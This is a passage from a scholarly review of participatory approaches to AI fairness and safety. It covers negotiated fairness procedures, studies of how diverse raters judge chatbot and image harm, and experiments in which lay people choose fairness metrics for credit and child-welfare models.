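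Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of "hard choices" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter to a similar degree but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. The welfare office arguably faces one when it chooses between giving honest applicants in both groups the same risk of being flagged and making a flag equally reliable in both. Chang had a single person in mind, but Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to many parties with different interests and unequal power, which makes specification political.

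They therefore set three tasks for anyone specifying a system. The parties have to negotiate requirements for the process and its outcomes, assign roles and responsibilities, and agree on how they will investigate, deliberate and decide. For the first task, the parties at the welfare office might agree on a metric and a tolerance. For the second, they might name who can change the decision threshold and who answers complaints. For the third, they might decide whether a deadlock goes to a vote, the city council or a judge.

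Each additional party makes the result more legitimate but agreement harder to reach. Dobbe and colleagues suggest settling in advance the questions that would otherwise prevent the system from operating successfully, and leaving the rest for stakeholders to judge in light of their own concerns. This is sensible, but a vendor could call a system successful while most complaints about it remain unresolved.

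Deciding by participation also leads to a regress, because people must first decide how to decide. In practice, the law or the organisation paying for the system will usually set the first procedure. Not every design decision is a hard choice, either. A model that makes fewer errors for both groups and has no added drawbacks is better, and engineers can adopt it without consulting the public. Finding out which decisions are hard takes technical work, so experts have a role even if the argument for broad participation is entirely right.

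Pressure to agree is another danger, because a group can reach consensus by wearing down the people who object. Masley warns in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* that appeals to values the majority supposedly shares can push minorities aside. Dobbe and colleagues would keep channels for dissent open throughout development and preserve the option of not designing the system if disagreement persists. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they treat dissent as a sign that the current rule may need changing.

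Giving every dissenter a veto would favour the previous practice, though. If the office abandons its model, caseworkers go on choosing whom to investigate, perhaps with larger gaps that nobody measures. A milder remedy is to publish the objections beside the requirement, so a court or a later review can consider them.

### The Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness

Curto and Comim's *SAF* (2023) turns the idea of negotiated fairness into a nine-stage procedure, the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness. A multidisciplinary development team runs it.

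| Stage | What the development team does | Part described for other stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Studies the setting and likely impacts, and identifies stakeholders | Agree fairness objectives, or conclude that nobody needs the system |
| 1 | Documents users' needs and justifies its ranking of them | Explain their needs |
| 2 | Recruits a diverse team and lists the risks of bias | Reach agreements with the team |
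| 3 | Frames the design and discrimination problems | Join design sessions and describe real cases of exclusion |
| 4 | Checks the data for quality, proxies and human influence | None |
| 5 | Programs the model and adds methods to reduce bias | None |
| 6 | Tests each known risk separately and revises the prototype | Give feedback |
| 7 | Launches the system and publishes measures of its impact | Help validate the launch |
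| 8 | Monitors the system and repeats the process when it changes | Revisit the objectives |

Most of the political decisions are made in Stage 0. The team first assesses the legal and social setting and makes a preliminary estimate of the system's impact. It then looks for everyone the system affects, inside and outside the company, with special attention to groups vulnerable to discrimination. The team and these people question the company's goals, such as efficiency and accuracy, and agree explicitly on fairness goals for the system. In later stages, the team turns that agreement into data, code and tests. In the last stage, it reopens the agreement whenever it revises or retunes the model.

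The two stages with no described role for outsiders are awkward to leave to engineers. In the Earnest case, a central complaint was about using a school's default rate, a choice that a team would probably make while working on data and code. Applicants could agree to good objectives at stage 0 and never hear about the variable that later counts against them.

Curto and Comim recognise that powerful participants may undervalue what vulnerable groups say. They want the team to plan for this before inviting anyone and to seek expert advice if necessary. This leaves the remedy to the team, which is the most powerful party involved. Mushkani and colleagues go further and propose community veto rights, governance checkpoints shared with the community, and budgets that cover costs such as childcare and travel. Their proposals draw on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 participants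 (nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates). The workshops are evidence of what professionals think communities should have, but not of how communities would use a veto.

Critics of participation often complain that asking people how to build a system hides the question of whether to build it. Maas and Moreno Inglés note that participants often don't have the option of refusing. Curto and Comim's Stage 0 addresses this in principle by saying that a team should not develop a system that stakeholders consider unnecessary. But by the time a development team exists, somebody has usually budgeted for a product, and the team may not welcome a refusal. An organisation would make refusal more credible by consulting before it signs a contract and by saying in advance who can stop the project. It would also have to accept a rejection like the one Amsterdam's Participation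 Council gave the city's welfare model.

Curto and Comim guard against participation washing by requiring the parties to publish their objectives and assess them periodically. They count participation as effective only if the system meets the agreed objectives on bias and the participants rate the process positively. Requiring both is useful because people can enjoy a process that changed nothing.

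Their safeguard against discriminatory agreements is less convincing. They propose that any agreement should at least satisfy demographic parity and "negative dominance", which in their example means that black applicants should not form the majority of those rejected for a job. Suppose 700 of 1,000 applicants are black, and the employer rejects 20% of black applicants and 20% of everyone else. Demographic parity holds, but black applicants make up 140 of the 200 people rejected, so the result fails negative dominance as their example describes it. The safeguard also imposes demographic parity before negotiation begins. When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity will usually conflict with equal error rates, which the participants may prefer.

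The procedure relies on people reasoning their way to terms that everyone can accept, and its stages include no vote or other rule for ending a deadlock. Curto and Comim acknowledged that they had not tested it in practice, and recommended starting with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify. Something like the welfare office would therefore suit a pilot better than a general-purpose model.

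### From lay concerns to policy proposals

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, use surveys instead of negotiation. Their method collects proposals that pair an actor with something it should do, such as "News publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism". They applied it to the effects of generative AI on news.

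The researchers began with harms that participants in earlier research had rated, and ranked them with a weight of 0.4 for severity and 0.2 each for plausibility, scale and effect on vulnerable groups. One of them, a policy expert, then replaced three of the top ten with harms that seemed easier to address through policy. The final list included misinformation, unemployment and addiction. For each harm, they used short stories written by the language model GPT-4 and set in the United States five years in the future, to give participants something concrete to respond to.

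In the first survey, 40 Americans recruited online each read three stories and, for each story, proposed four actions and who should take each one. The researchers merged duplicates and removed proposals that policy could not implement, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content. The remaining 228 proposals covered 12 kinds of actor and 41 kinds of action. Government was the actor in 27% of them, technology companies in 26% and news publishers in 21%.

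In the second survey, 86 other Americans rated their agreement with proposals from 1 to 7 and judged which should take priority. Average agreement was high, at 5.65. News publishers were the actor in 36% of the proposals that ranked in the top five priorities for their harm, and government in only 10%. Fact-checking ranked highest, while bans and strict limits tended to rank near the bottom. Only one person had suggested requiring users' consent before companies train personalisation algorithms, so a simple count of suggestions would have ranked it low, but it was among the highest priorities for its harm.

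Finally, the language model GPT-4o condensed the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers. The sheets marked a proposal as having lower consensus if the standard deviation of its agreement scores was above 1.5, the average for the survey. The label is relative, so some proposals would receive it even in a survey where everyone broadly agreed.

Only one expert, a member of the research team, judged whether the fact sheets were useful. Barnett and colleagues didn't test them with policymakers, and they stress that their sample didn't represent any particular population. They also found some proposals impractical or dangerous, such as having governments punish people for spreading false information, which could lead to censorship. They present the method as an aid to brainstorming, and the evidence supports that use.

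This method has a clear limit as a way of hearing minorities. Based on the second survey's numbers, each proposal received about 16 ratings on average. About 9% of the participants were black, so a typical proposal probably had one or two ratings from black participants. The standard deviation could show that people disagreed, but not whether they were divided by race or any other group.

The survey avoided some of the pressures of a meeting, since no manager could talk over an anonymous respondent. But participants couldn't question an expert, hear from someone the harm had affected, or change their minds through discussion. They also had no power over the outcome. The researchers chose the harms, merged the answers and decided what counted as policy, and policymakers could ignore the fact sheet. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and Barnett and colleagues say they aren't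 trying to replace policymakers.

### Where evidence could decide

Evidence cannot settle all of this dispute. Someone who believes that people have a right to a say will still believe it even if their input does not improve a system. But both sides also make factual claims that could turn out to be wrong.

Advocates of participation expect that lay people can choose a metric and a tolerance if someone explains the options well, while sceptics expect vague or contradictory demands. Barnett and colleagues' participants readily named actors and actions, but "Schools should promote healthy behavior of generative AI consumption" is no more testable than the loan requirement about "financial background". A better test would be to show affected people a working model, ask them to set limits on its errors, and check whether their answers are consistent and whether an engineer could implement them.

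Inviting a representative of each vulnerable group makes most sense if members of a group largely agree with each other and differ from outsiders. If people differ as much within groups as between them, a representative may express mainly her own views, and a panel that looks balanced could miss the main disagreements. Researchers can check this by having many people judge the same cases and measuring how much group membership explains the variation in their judgments.

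Even many supporters of participation doubt that it changes decisions. They suspect that organisations listen and then do what they had already planned. The test is to compare the written requirements before and after people took part, and to look for changes that the organisation would not have made by itself. The clearest case would be a cancelled project that the organisation had wanted to go ahead with.

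## Experiments on how people rate harm differently

Rating experiments, in which many people judge the same material, can show how well one person could represent a group. This also matters to any company that filters chatbot output, because the choice of raters may change what the filter blocks.

Developers have often averaged their raters' opinions, which removes the disagreement from the data. *DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced an early dataset that kept the disagreement, in which a large and diverse pool of raters judged the safety of conversations between people and a chatbot. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part has 990 conversations and 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, with about 72 answers per question. Later studies also chose material that people would disagree about, recruited raters by combinations of traits, and asked them about their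 values and experiences.

### 150 prompts and 100 raters

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, wanted borderline cases because most safety datasets consist largely of requests that are obviously fine or obviously terrible. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from harmless (level 0.0) to clearly harmful (level 1.0). Their instructions included an example in which someone asks at level 0.0 how a pin tumbler lock works, at 0.5 how to open a basic lock with everyday items, and at 1.0 how to pick a house lock quickly and quietly without leaving a trace.

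This produced 62,612 prompts. Two other AI models labelled each prompt with the harmful actions and effects that might follow from it and the human values at stake. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters a candidate set and keeps the better versions, then picked 150 of them. Li and colleagues set it to aim for 64% of prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 2% at the two extremes, to cover the types of harm evenly, and to take at most two versions of any original request.

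They then recruited participants in the United States online. After they excluded eight people who failed attention checks, 100 remained, each of whom had rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Raters had to imagine that an AI assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt. A question about the weather in Seattle marked 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders marked 100. Between those points, raters used their own values. Among a few extra prompts included as a check, the obviously harmful ones averaged 92 and the obviously benign ones averaged 7.

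People disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One prompt that divided people was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Either a nursing student or someone at risk of self-harm might send it.

This peak is partly arithmetic, because people's ratings can't differ much when their average is near 0 or 100. But a similar pattern appears when raters choose between categories. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analysed online posts that raters had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Raters disagreed about 68% of the offensive posts, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. In 43% of the disputed posts, raters were split only between "hateful" and "offensive". A company that bans hate speech but allows offensive speech therefore relies on the distinction its raters disagree about most.

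### How much a rater's traits explain

Li and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much of the variance in the ratings they could explain with facts about the prompts or the people.

| Information in the regression | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Harms and values in the prompt | 27% |
| Raters' demographic and psychological traits | 2% |
| Those traits and their interactions | 7% |

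Prompts that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings than prompts about psychological or social harm, which are less direct. Some of the raters' traits also interacted, meaning that the effect of one trait depended on another. For example, political differences were larger among people who had experienced online abuse.

People gave higher ratings if they had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ratings. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not predict ratings on their own, although some of them changed how much weight people gave to particular harms. The test of race was weak because most participants were white and the analysis put everyone else into a single category.

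Li and colleagues say their design limits how much of the variation traits can explain, because most of it comes from the prompts. This is fair, since differences between people will look small if the prompts range from innocent questions to requests for help with crimes. A rough correction is to remove the variation that comes from the prompts. Their best prompt-only model, which used a language model's internal representation of the text, explained 39% of the variance. Traits would account for about 4% of the remaining 61%, and traits with interactions for about 11%. So the design makes traits look less important than they are, but even a long questionnaire leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Some of the unexplained disagreement is presumably noise, such as a moment's inattention.

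Another problem is that the trait regressions accounted for consistent differences between prompts but not between individual raters. If one graduate in the sample is very lenient, her 150 low ratings can look like 150 separate pieces of evidence about education.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful language, giving each rater a personal baseline in the statistical model. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no rater trait predicted ratings by itself once these baselines were included. An earlier analysis by one dataset's creators had found demographic differences, and Maurer and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because that analysis lacked such baselines.

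Some combined effects did remain. In the hate-speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone could miss this because the two effects are opposite.

In their largest dataset, the rater traits associated with ratings in all three samples were whether the rater thought the particular comment was fine to see and whether they thought it should be removed, and asking about either is close to asking for the rating again.

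### Predicting one person's ratings

Li and colleagues also tested whether AI models could predict individual people's ratings. They gave each model ratings for 100 prompts and asked it to predict a person's ratings of the other 50. When the examples were the average ratings of all participants, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was off by about 25 points on the 100-point scale, hardly better than the 26 points it was off by with no examples. When the examples were the person's own ratings, it was off by about 20.

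The error of SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model, fell from 36 to 31 points. WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, had an error of 40 points when it gave a plain yes or no, slightly worse than the 39 points from random guessing. Its error fell to 36 points when Li and colleagues used its probabilities instead.

Personalisation cut the error by 23% for GPT-4.1 and 14% for SafetyAnalyst. An error of 20 points is still large when the system must either answer or refuse a borderline request. Personalisation makes most sense when the user is the only person at risk. If a chatbot writes something degrading about someone else, the user's tolerance for such text hardly settles whether it is acceptable.

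People's past ratings predict their future ratings better than their demographics do. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on individual ratings from five datasets, including part of DICES. Adding raters' age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for people whose ratings were in the training data. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater, which linked that person's ratings together, improved them much more. For new raters, demographics added almost nothing.

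Most of the gain came from raters with a unique combination of traits, so the model had used the profiles to identify individual raters. This somewhat weakens the case for using demographic profiles to simulate people. However, the study covered only American raters and four traits, and richer profiles might do better.

### Images rated by thirty groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, describe DIVE, a dataset of 1,000 AI-generated images with safety ratings from a pool of people balanced across 30 groups. Each group combined one of five ethnicities, one of three age groups and one of two genders. After quality checks, 637 raters in the United States and Britain remained, about 21 per group. Each person rated roughly 50 images, and members of 20 to 30 groups saw each image.

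The images came from a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Five professionals trained in safety policy had already judged each image, and Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which opinions were split. The new raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful it was to them and on how harmful they thought others would find it.

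For harm to themselves, black raters gave an average score of 1.20 and white raters 0.77. Women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while the averages for the three age groups were almost identical. After adjusting for age, gender and topic, the chance that a black rater gave a higher score than a white rater was 57%, where 50% would mean no difference. For harm to others, it was only 53%. People from different groups apparently agree more about what will bother others than about what bothers them.

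Differences of this size can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated small safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings per image from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters passed. White raters passed 17 that non-white raters flagged. Each group's disagreements covered about 4% to 6% of the bias images, so a company that reviews millions of images would face many of them.

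The policy-trained raters called 24% of all the images unsafe. Compared with the most common score among the diverse raters, they missed more problems in the bias category than in the sexual or violent ones, and two automatic safety classifiers also missed many bias problems. Calling these problems missed means assuming that the diverse raters were right. The selection of images also exaggerates the contrast, because all five policy raters had considered 366 of the 1,000 images safe and only the person who submitted each one had called it unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues did not know the policy raters' demographics, so they could not separate the effect of training from that of background.

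*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by people outside it. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. A filter trained only on outsiders' ratings could therefore let through some content that hurts a group and block other content that its members accept.

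### Different views or different use of the scale

Two people can see the same amount of harm in an image and still give it different scores if one of them rarely goes above 2. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures to help separate such differences in scale use from real disagreement. Both compare a group's scores with a yes/no reference, which can come from the policy-trained raters or from the other people in the crowd.

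One measure, called weighted recall area, is the chance that an image labelled unsafe in the reference gets a higher score than one labelled safe.

The other, monotonic precision area, concerns ordering, meaning whether each step up the scale signals more danger. Let P(s) be the share of images with score s that the reference calls unsafe, and M(i) the largest of P(0), P(1), …, P(i). On a scale from 0 to 4, the measure is

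ordering = (1/6) × the sum of [P(s) − M(i)] over all pairs of scores with i < s

The 6 is the largest total possible, so a perfect result is 1. In a hypothetical example, two groups use the ends of the scale in the same way but differ in the middle:

| | P(0) | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 85% | 0.63 |
| Second group | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 85% | 0.50 |

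In the second group, a score of 3 indicates no more danger than a score of 1. Its members may be using the middle of the scale carelessly, or they may see differences in harm that the reference doesn't capture. The number doesn't show which is true, so Mishra and colleagues recommend looking at the images themselves.

With the policy-trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest ordering scores in the DIVE ratings, but their separation scores were similar to everyone else's. On sexual images, for example, Latinx raters scored 0.34 on ordering and 0.62 on separation, while white raters scored 0.45 and 0.64. The two groups distinguished safe from unsafe images about equally well by the policy's standard, but differed over how harmful the images were.

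Black groups came last on both measures when the rest of the crowd was the reference. But on bias images, black and Latinx raters were the most responsive of the five ethnicities when the policy-trained raters were the reference. How good a group's judgment looks can therefore depend on whose ratings are treated as correct.

The measures also varied between groups of raters on 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups who considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups agreed less with the rest of the crowd on how to order the comments by toxicity. Raters aged 18 to 24 matched the crowd best, possibly because they knew the slang.

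Mishra and colleagues warn against using the measures to exclude groups, but suggest choosing the most responsive raters within every group when a company wants to improve training on its guidelines. This seems risky because, if the guidelines are the reference, the company will tend to select the Black raters, Latinx raters and so on who already agree with them. The panel will then look diverse but have lost most of its dissent. Asking people to rank answers, as OpenAI did in a survey, avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, but a ranking doesn't show whether anyone finds the top answer acceptable.

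### Group averages and individual people

The DIVE results, which seem to make demographics important, are compatible with the PluriHarms regressions, in which demographics look nearly useless. A real difference between group averages can be of very little use for predicting one person's score. For example, if the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and a member of one group has a 57% chance of scoring higher than a member of the other, the averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart and group membership explains only about 1.5% of the variance. Ratings from 0 to 4 don't follow a bell curve, so these figures are only an illustration.

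Rastogi and colleagues also measured agreement directly, with an index on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Overall agreement was 0.24. For some of the groups, agreement among members and agreement with everyone else were as follows:

| Group | Among members | With everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| White | 0.27 | 0.25 |
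| Black | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Black, aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| East Asian, aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Rastogi and colleagues call demographics a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints. Their figures support this well for younger black raters but much less well for most other groups. Older East Asian raters, for example, agreed with each other less than with raters outside their group. This may be partly because the recruitment put Middle Eastern and East Asian people in the same category.

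One Latinx rater is a poor stand-in for Latinx people in general, because another Latinx rater would disagree with her about as often as an outsider would. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which studies slurs that communities have reclaimed, makes the related criticism that comparing insiders with outsiders treats all insiders as if they experienced hateful language in the same way.

Demographic balance is still useful, because an all-white panel would probably pass some biased images that a mixed one would flag. But a panel can match the census without including anyone who objects to a particular kind of output. If the important divide is between people who have suffered online abuse and people who haven't, a company has to ask about abuse when it recruits. It could also have a larger pool rate a first batch of cases, then invite people who disagreed to join the panel.

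Maurer and colleagues suggest spending more of the budget on the items where it matters, for example by having many women of different backgrounds rate texts with slurs against women. This would at least show whether women disagree among themselves, which a single female representative cannot do.

### What a score leaves out

Most ratings are first reactions. In the study by Li and colleagues, the median participant took 65 minutes to answer 60 questions about values, personality and AI and then rate 150 prompts, which leaves less than half a minute per prompt. Participants did not hear opposing arguments or have to defend their scores.

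Discussion can change judgments. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) reports on a project in which people evaluated city streets, first individually and then in small groups. In several cases the discussion led them to reinterpret a criterion, notice something new or revise a rating, and the group's judgment was not simply the average of its members' scores, though some disagreement remained. Judging streets is very different from judging chatbot output, so this doesn't predict how discussion would change people's judgments on a question about self-harm, but it is a reason not to treat individual ratings as settled opinions.

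A rating also doesn't show why the rater chose it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters had left. One image showed a sleeping man covered in red, and its prompt had asked for paint. Most raters who called it harmful gave violence as the reason, but some commented that the red only looked like blood and that people would misunderstand the image without the explanation. Others complained about distorted faces and poor image quality, which the safety categories did not cover. The comments don't represent all raters equally, because a third left none and 14% wrote more than 20 each.

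Wang and colleagues also found that the task's instructions affected which images people flagged and the moral reasons they gave. A company that rewrites its rating guidelines may therefore change how much harm it measures without changing the product.

Ratings can't establish how much harm anyone suffered. The DIVE form asked how "harmful or offensive" an image was, which combines harm and offence, two things Feinberg treated separately. The people such images hurt most may also have been missing, since Rastogi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies with harmful content. To measure actual harm, researchers would have to track what happens to users, including the student whose legitimate question about self-harm the chatbot refused and the person in danger whose question it answered.

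## Studies in which affected people choose the fairness criteria

People can judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful in less than half a minute. Choosing a fairness criterion takes longer, because they first have to learn what the criteria mean, then decide which traits to cover and how large a gap to accept. Sceptics of participation doubt that people without AI expertise can do this well. Several research teams have tested this, mostly with credit models.

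Some researchers infer which fairness metric people favour without explaining the mathematics to them. *EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024) describes studies in which participants said which of two models discriminated more, or divided money among loan applicants, and the researchers then worked out which metric best fitted the answers. The participants never saw that metric, so they could not object to it. Other teams explain the metrics and ask people directly.

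### Twelve people and a child-abuse hotline

In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) developed an early method of this kind that combines an interactive display with an interview. They wanted to avoid failures like that of a proposed timetable for Boston's schools. Its designers tried to cut bus costs and improve racial equity but overlooked families with children at more than one school. The researchers' example was a model like the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

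The researchers interviewed eight people from university social-work programmes and four parents by video, for about 90 minutes each. Participants thought aloud as they compared pairs of synthetic cases, said which pairs the model should treat alike, and looked up its error rates for groups of their choice. They were also asked whether a fair model should meet three criteria for each of five traits: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

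| Criterion | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equalised odds (equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates) | 66.7% |
| Statistical parity | 43.3% |
| Unawareness (the model does not use the trait) | 41.7% |

Participants who worried about the same thing sometimes wanted opposite remedies. One parent wanted the model to ignore race because using it would introduce racism, while a social-work student wanted the model to use race to correct for racism. Only two of the 12 wanted the model to ignore the child's age, and one participant pointed out that a child who can't yet talk is at higher risk.

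Critics of the child-welfare system often cite the high share of black children among those it investigates, which is a complaint about a lack of statistical parity. Yet only six of the 12 participants thought a fair model needed parity by race. Several objected to parity because they expected the true risk to differ between some groups. This is the problem of unequal base rates, which they noticed without seeing any equations.

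Equalised odds was popular because people wanted the model to be both very accurate and equally accurate for everyone. Many of them would not lower its accuracy for one group to match its accuracy for another, which is one way an engineer might achieve equalised odds.

The percentages are less precise than they look, because participants understood the questions differently. When asked about statistical parity, some considered whether it was enough to make a model fair, some whether a fair model needed it, and others whether anyone should force a model to achieve it. Someone who would welcome equal rates but not impose them could reasonably answer yes or no. Some participants also called a decision unfair because they thought it was wrong.

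People agreed even less about individual cases. They were unanimous on only one of the 14 pairs that everyone judged, where they prioritised the case with the more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people would have put the younger child first and five treated the children equally.

For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues did not interview children or parents who had dealt with the county's child-welfare system, so none of the participants came from the families that the real tool scores. Three of the eight people from social-work programmes had never been social workers. The study still shows that people can give an engineer useful reasons for a fairness criterion.

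### Thirty people and an old German credit file

In *I think this is fair*, Luo and colleagues let lay people choose all three parts of a fairness requirement: the groups, the metrics and the tolerances. They recruited 30 people through social media and university channels. Each participant spent nearly two hours in person with a researcher and received a £15 voucher.

The data came from the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. The dataset is dated, with amounts in Deutsche marks and a feature for whether the applicant has a registered telephone. The researchers trained a simple model to label applicants as good or bad credit, and it was right about 76% of the time. Participants could inspect 200 applicants and see the model's prediction and the true label for each. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would have rated them, because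 people tend to think a system is fairer when it decides in their favour.

Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 26 of the 30 people. The other four held a view called affordability fairness, in which a fair model relies on information about whether someone can afford the loan. They were judging the model's inputs, but the study was about its outputs. Three of the 26 also wanted the model to leave out certain features, and the researchers excluded those parts of their answers. This made the remaining answers easier to compare, but it left out evidence that seven of the 30 people judged fairness at least partly by the model's inputs.

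AI experts who use this dataset usually check three features: age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The 26 participants chose 6.15 features on average, and together they picked all 20 except the amount of credit. Gender and foreign-worker status were the most popular, with 21 people each, followed by age with 20. But 15 people also chose telephone registration, which one of them called "just nonsense", and 12 chose the number of dependants. Eight participants ranked a feature other than the experts' three first.

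The most common reason, given by 16 people, was that a feature had nothing to do with repaying a loan. This criterion is broader than the list of traits in anti-discrimination law. Applicants and the bank could also disagree about how to apply it, because having a registered telephone might predict repayment even if applicants consider it irrelevant. The argument over school default rates in the Earnest case was similar.

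### The metrics they chose

Participants then paired features with metrics, producing 128 pairs. They could choose from eight metrics or describe their own.

| Metric | What it requires of a lender | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this feature would not change the decision | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own definition, usually a combination | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among creditworthy people | 20 |
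| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as savings | 18 |
| Consistency | Similar applicants get similar decisions | 18 |
| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among creditworthy people, and also among the rest | 10 |
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | 0 |

These totals count choices, not people, and a few participants made many of the choices. According to the full list of answers, two people made 14 of the 20 choices of equal opportunity. Ten people made all the custom choices, and one of them made eight by applying the same combination to every feature. Thirteen people chose counterfactual fairness at least once, more than chose any other criterion in the table.

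This criterion's popularity is a little hard to interpret, because a model that never receives a feature automatically passes the prototype's test of counterfactual fairness, even if other data act as a proxy for that feature. A participant who chose counterfactual fairness for the telephone feature was therefore asking for almost the same thing as one who wanted the model to leave the feature out, but Luo and colleagues counted the first answer and excluded the second.

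Some of the custom metrics weren't new. Two participants combined equal opportunity with the "true negative rate". If they meant that the true positive and true negative rates should both be equal across groups, their metric was equalised odds, which was already one of the options offered.

Twenty of the 26 used different metrics for different features. One wanted consistency for credit history, equal opportunity for foreign workers and conditional statistical parity for gender. AI experts often apply one metric to everything, which is simpler to test but assumes that every kind of unfairness has the same form.

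Luo and colleagues say that everyone understood the tasks, judging by how they explained their choices. A few of the explanations suggest otherwise.

 

One participant explained a preference for equalised odds by saying that foreign workers should get good ratings "at the same rates as people in the native population", which sounds closer to statistical parity. Another expected that a model satisfying consistency would also satisfy counterfactual fairness. However, if most applicants' closest matches are of their own gender, a model can treat close matches alike and still change its answer when someone's gender changes.

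Ten participants changed their priorities before the end of the session, usually by moving a single feature up or down. An organisation that asks people only once, at the start, could record preferences they would revise within two hours.

The sample is weak evidence of how common each preference is among borrowers. Of the 26 people, 24 were under 40, all but one had a university degree, and 15 had never applied for a loan. None of them stood to gain or lose credit through their answers.

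### How much unfairness they would accept

For each pair, participants set a tolerance between 0% and 100%, meaning the largest acceptable deviation from the metric's ideal value. The averages for the most common pairings were low:

| Feature and metric | Average tolerance |
|---|---|
| Age, counterfactual fairness | 6% |
| Telephone, counterfactual fairness | 4.75% |
| Dependants, conditional statistical parity | 3.5% |
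| Foreign worker, equalised odds | 3.2% |

Individual answers ranged from 0% to 40%. Luo and colleagues conclude that participants were stricter than AI experts, who often use a 10% difference or an 80% ratio.

That comparison is shaky, because the percentages measure different things. A tolerance of 6% for counterfactual fairness means changing the feature may alter the decision for up to 6% of applicants. The experts' 10% usually refers to a gap between two groups' rates, so a model could easily be within one limit and outside the other.

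The wording of the question may also have encouraged low numbers. The researchers asked for the "maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept", and few people like to say they accept a lot of unfairness. The prototype did not retrain the model to meet the chosen limit, so participants couldn't see whether a stricter limit would make the model less accurate or cause other applicants to lose their loans. Even so, 13 people accepted some unfairness, partly because they doubted that perfection was feasible.

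Some of these limits would be impossible to check on the data participants saw. Only 15 of the 200 applicants were women who had held their job for more than four years. The model rated 14 of them (93%) as good credit, compared with 91% of the men who had held their job that long. One different decision would change the women's rate by almost seven percentage points, so a tolerance of 3.5% is smaller than the effect of a single applicant. A written requirement would need to specify how many people a test must include, which nobody asked the participants to consider.

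### Inventing criteria

In a follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) gave people more room to define fairness themselves. The study again used the German credit data. The 18 participants first described fairness in their own words. They then saw explanations of eight existing metrics and turned their ideas into criteria that a computer could check. When the prototype couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote code for it during the session.

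Together they produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

So 32 of the 47 criteria were self-defined in some way, and 17 of the 18 people created at least one of these.

One participant's criterion concerned the weights in the model, the numbers that determine how much each feature affects the score. Credit history and savings had to have some weight, gender and age had to have none, and credit history had to outweigh every other feature. Writing w for a weight, this becomes:

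- w(credit history) ≠ 0 and w(savings) ≠ 0
- w(gender) = 0 and w(age) = 0
- w(credit history) > w(any other feature)

An engineer can check this in seconds in a simple model with one weight per feature. For more complex models, engineers need additional techniques to estimate each feature's contribution. Like unawareness, the rule does not restrict the use of proxies.

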